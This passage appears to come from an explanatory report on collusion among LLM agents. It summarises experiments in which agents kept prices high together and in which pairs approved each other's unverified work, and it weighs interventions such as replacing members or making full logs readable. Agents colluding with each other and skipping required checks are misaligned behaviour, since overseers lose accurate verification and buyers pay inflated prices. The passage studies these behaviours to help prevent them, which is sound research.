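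If the reward continued, collusion often returned. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it returned more often when one of the original agents remained than when both were new. DeepSeek agents started colluding so readily that keeping an original agent made no difference. Collusion also formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was based on a different model. A more radical change of members, such as adding agents that aren't LLMs, may work better. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), LLM agents could not sustain high prices against Q-learning agents, simpler programs that learn by trial and error. The number of sellers also mattered. Prices were 22% higher with two LLM sellers and 36% higher with three, but only 3% higher with five.

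These results help show which behaviours persist when agents in a group are replaced. The pair's habit of accepting unverified work depended on what at least one member remembered, so it didn't belong to the pair over and above its members. But focusing only on the members would overlook the reward, which could produce the same behaviour in a new pair.

The most effective intervention in Cahyono's experiment changed the conditions that had made the rule impossible to follow. When the channel could carry complete logs, the agents read them. Cahyono then gave one agent in each pair faulty work, and its partner accepted the work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted none. The change therefore worked for both old and new members, and nobody had to detect or punish a violation first. Cahyono knew the cause because it was part of the game's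 design, but an overseer of a real collective would have to find it. On the panel, the cause might be an instruction to read every line of updates that are too long for any agent to read. If the agents have learned to approve such updates from a summary, the company should shorten the updates or divide the reading before it replaces any agents.
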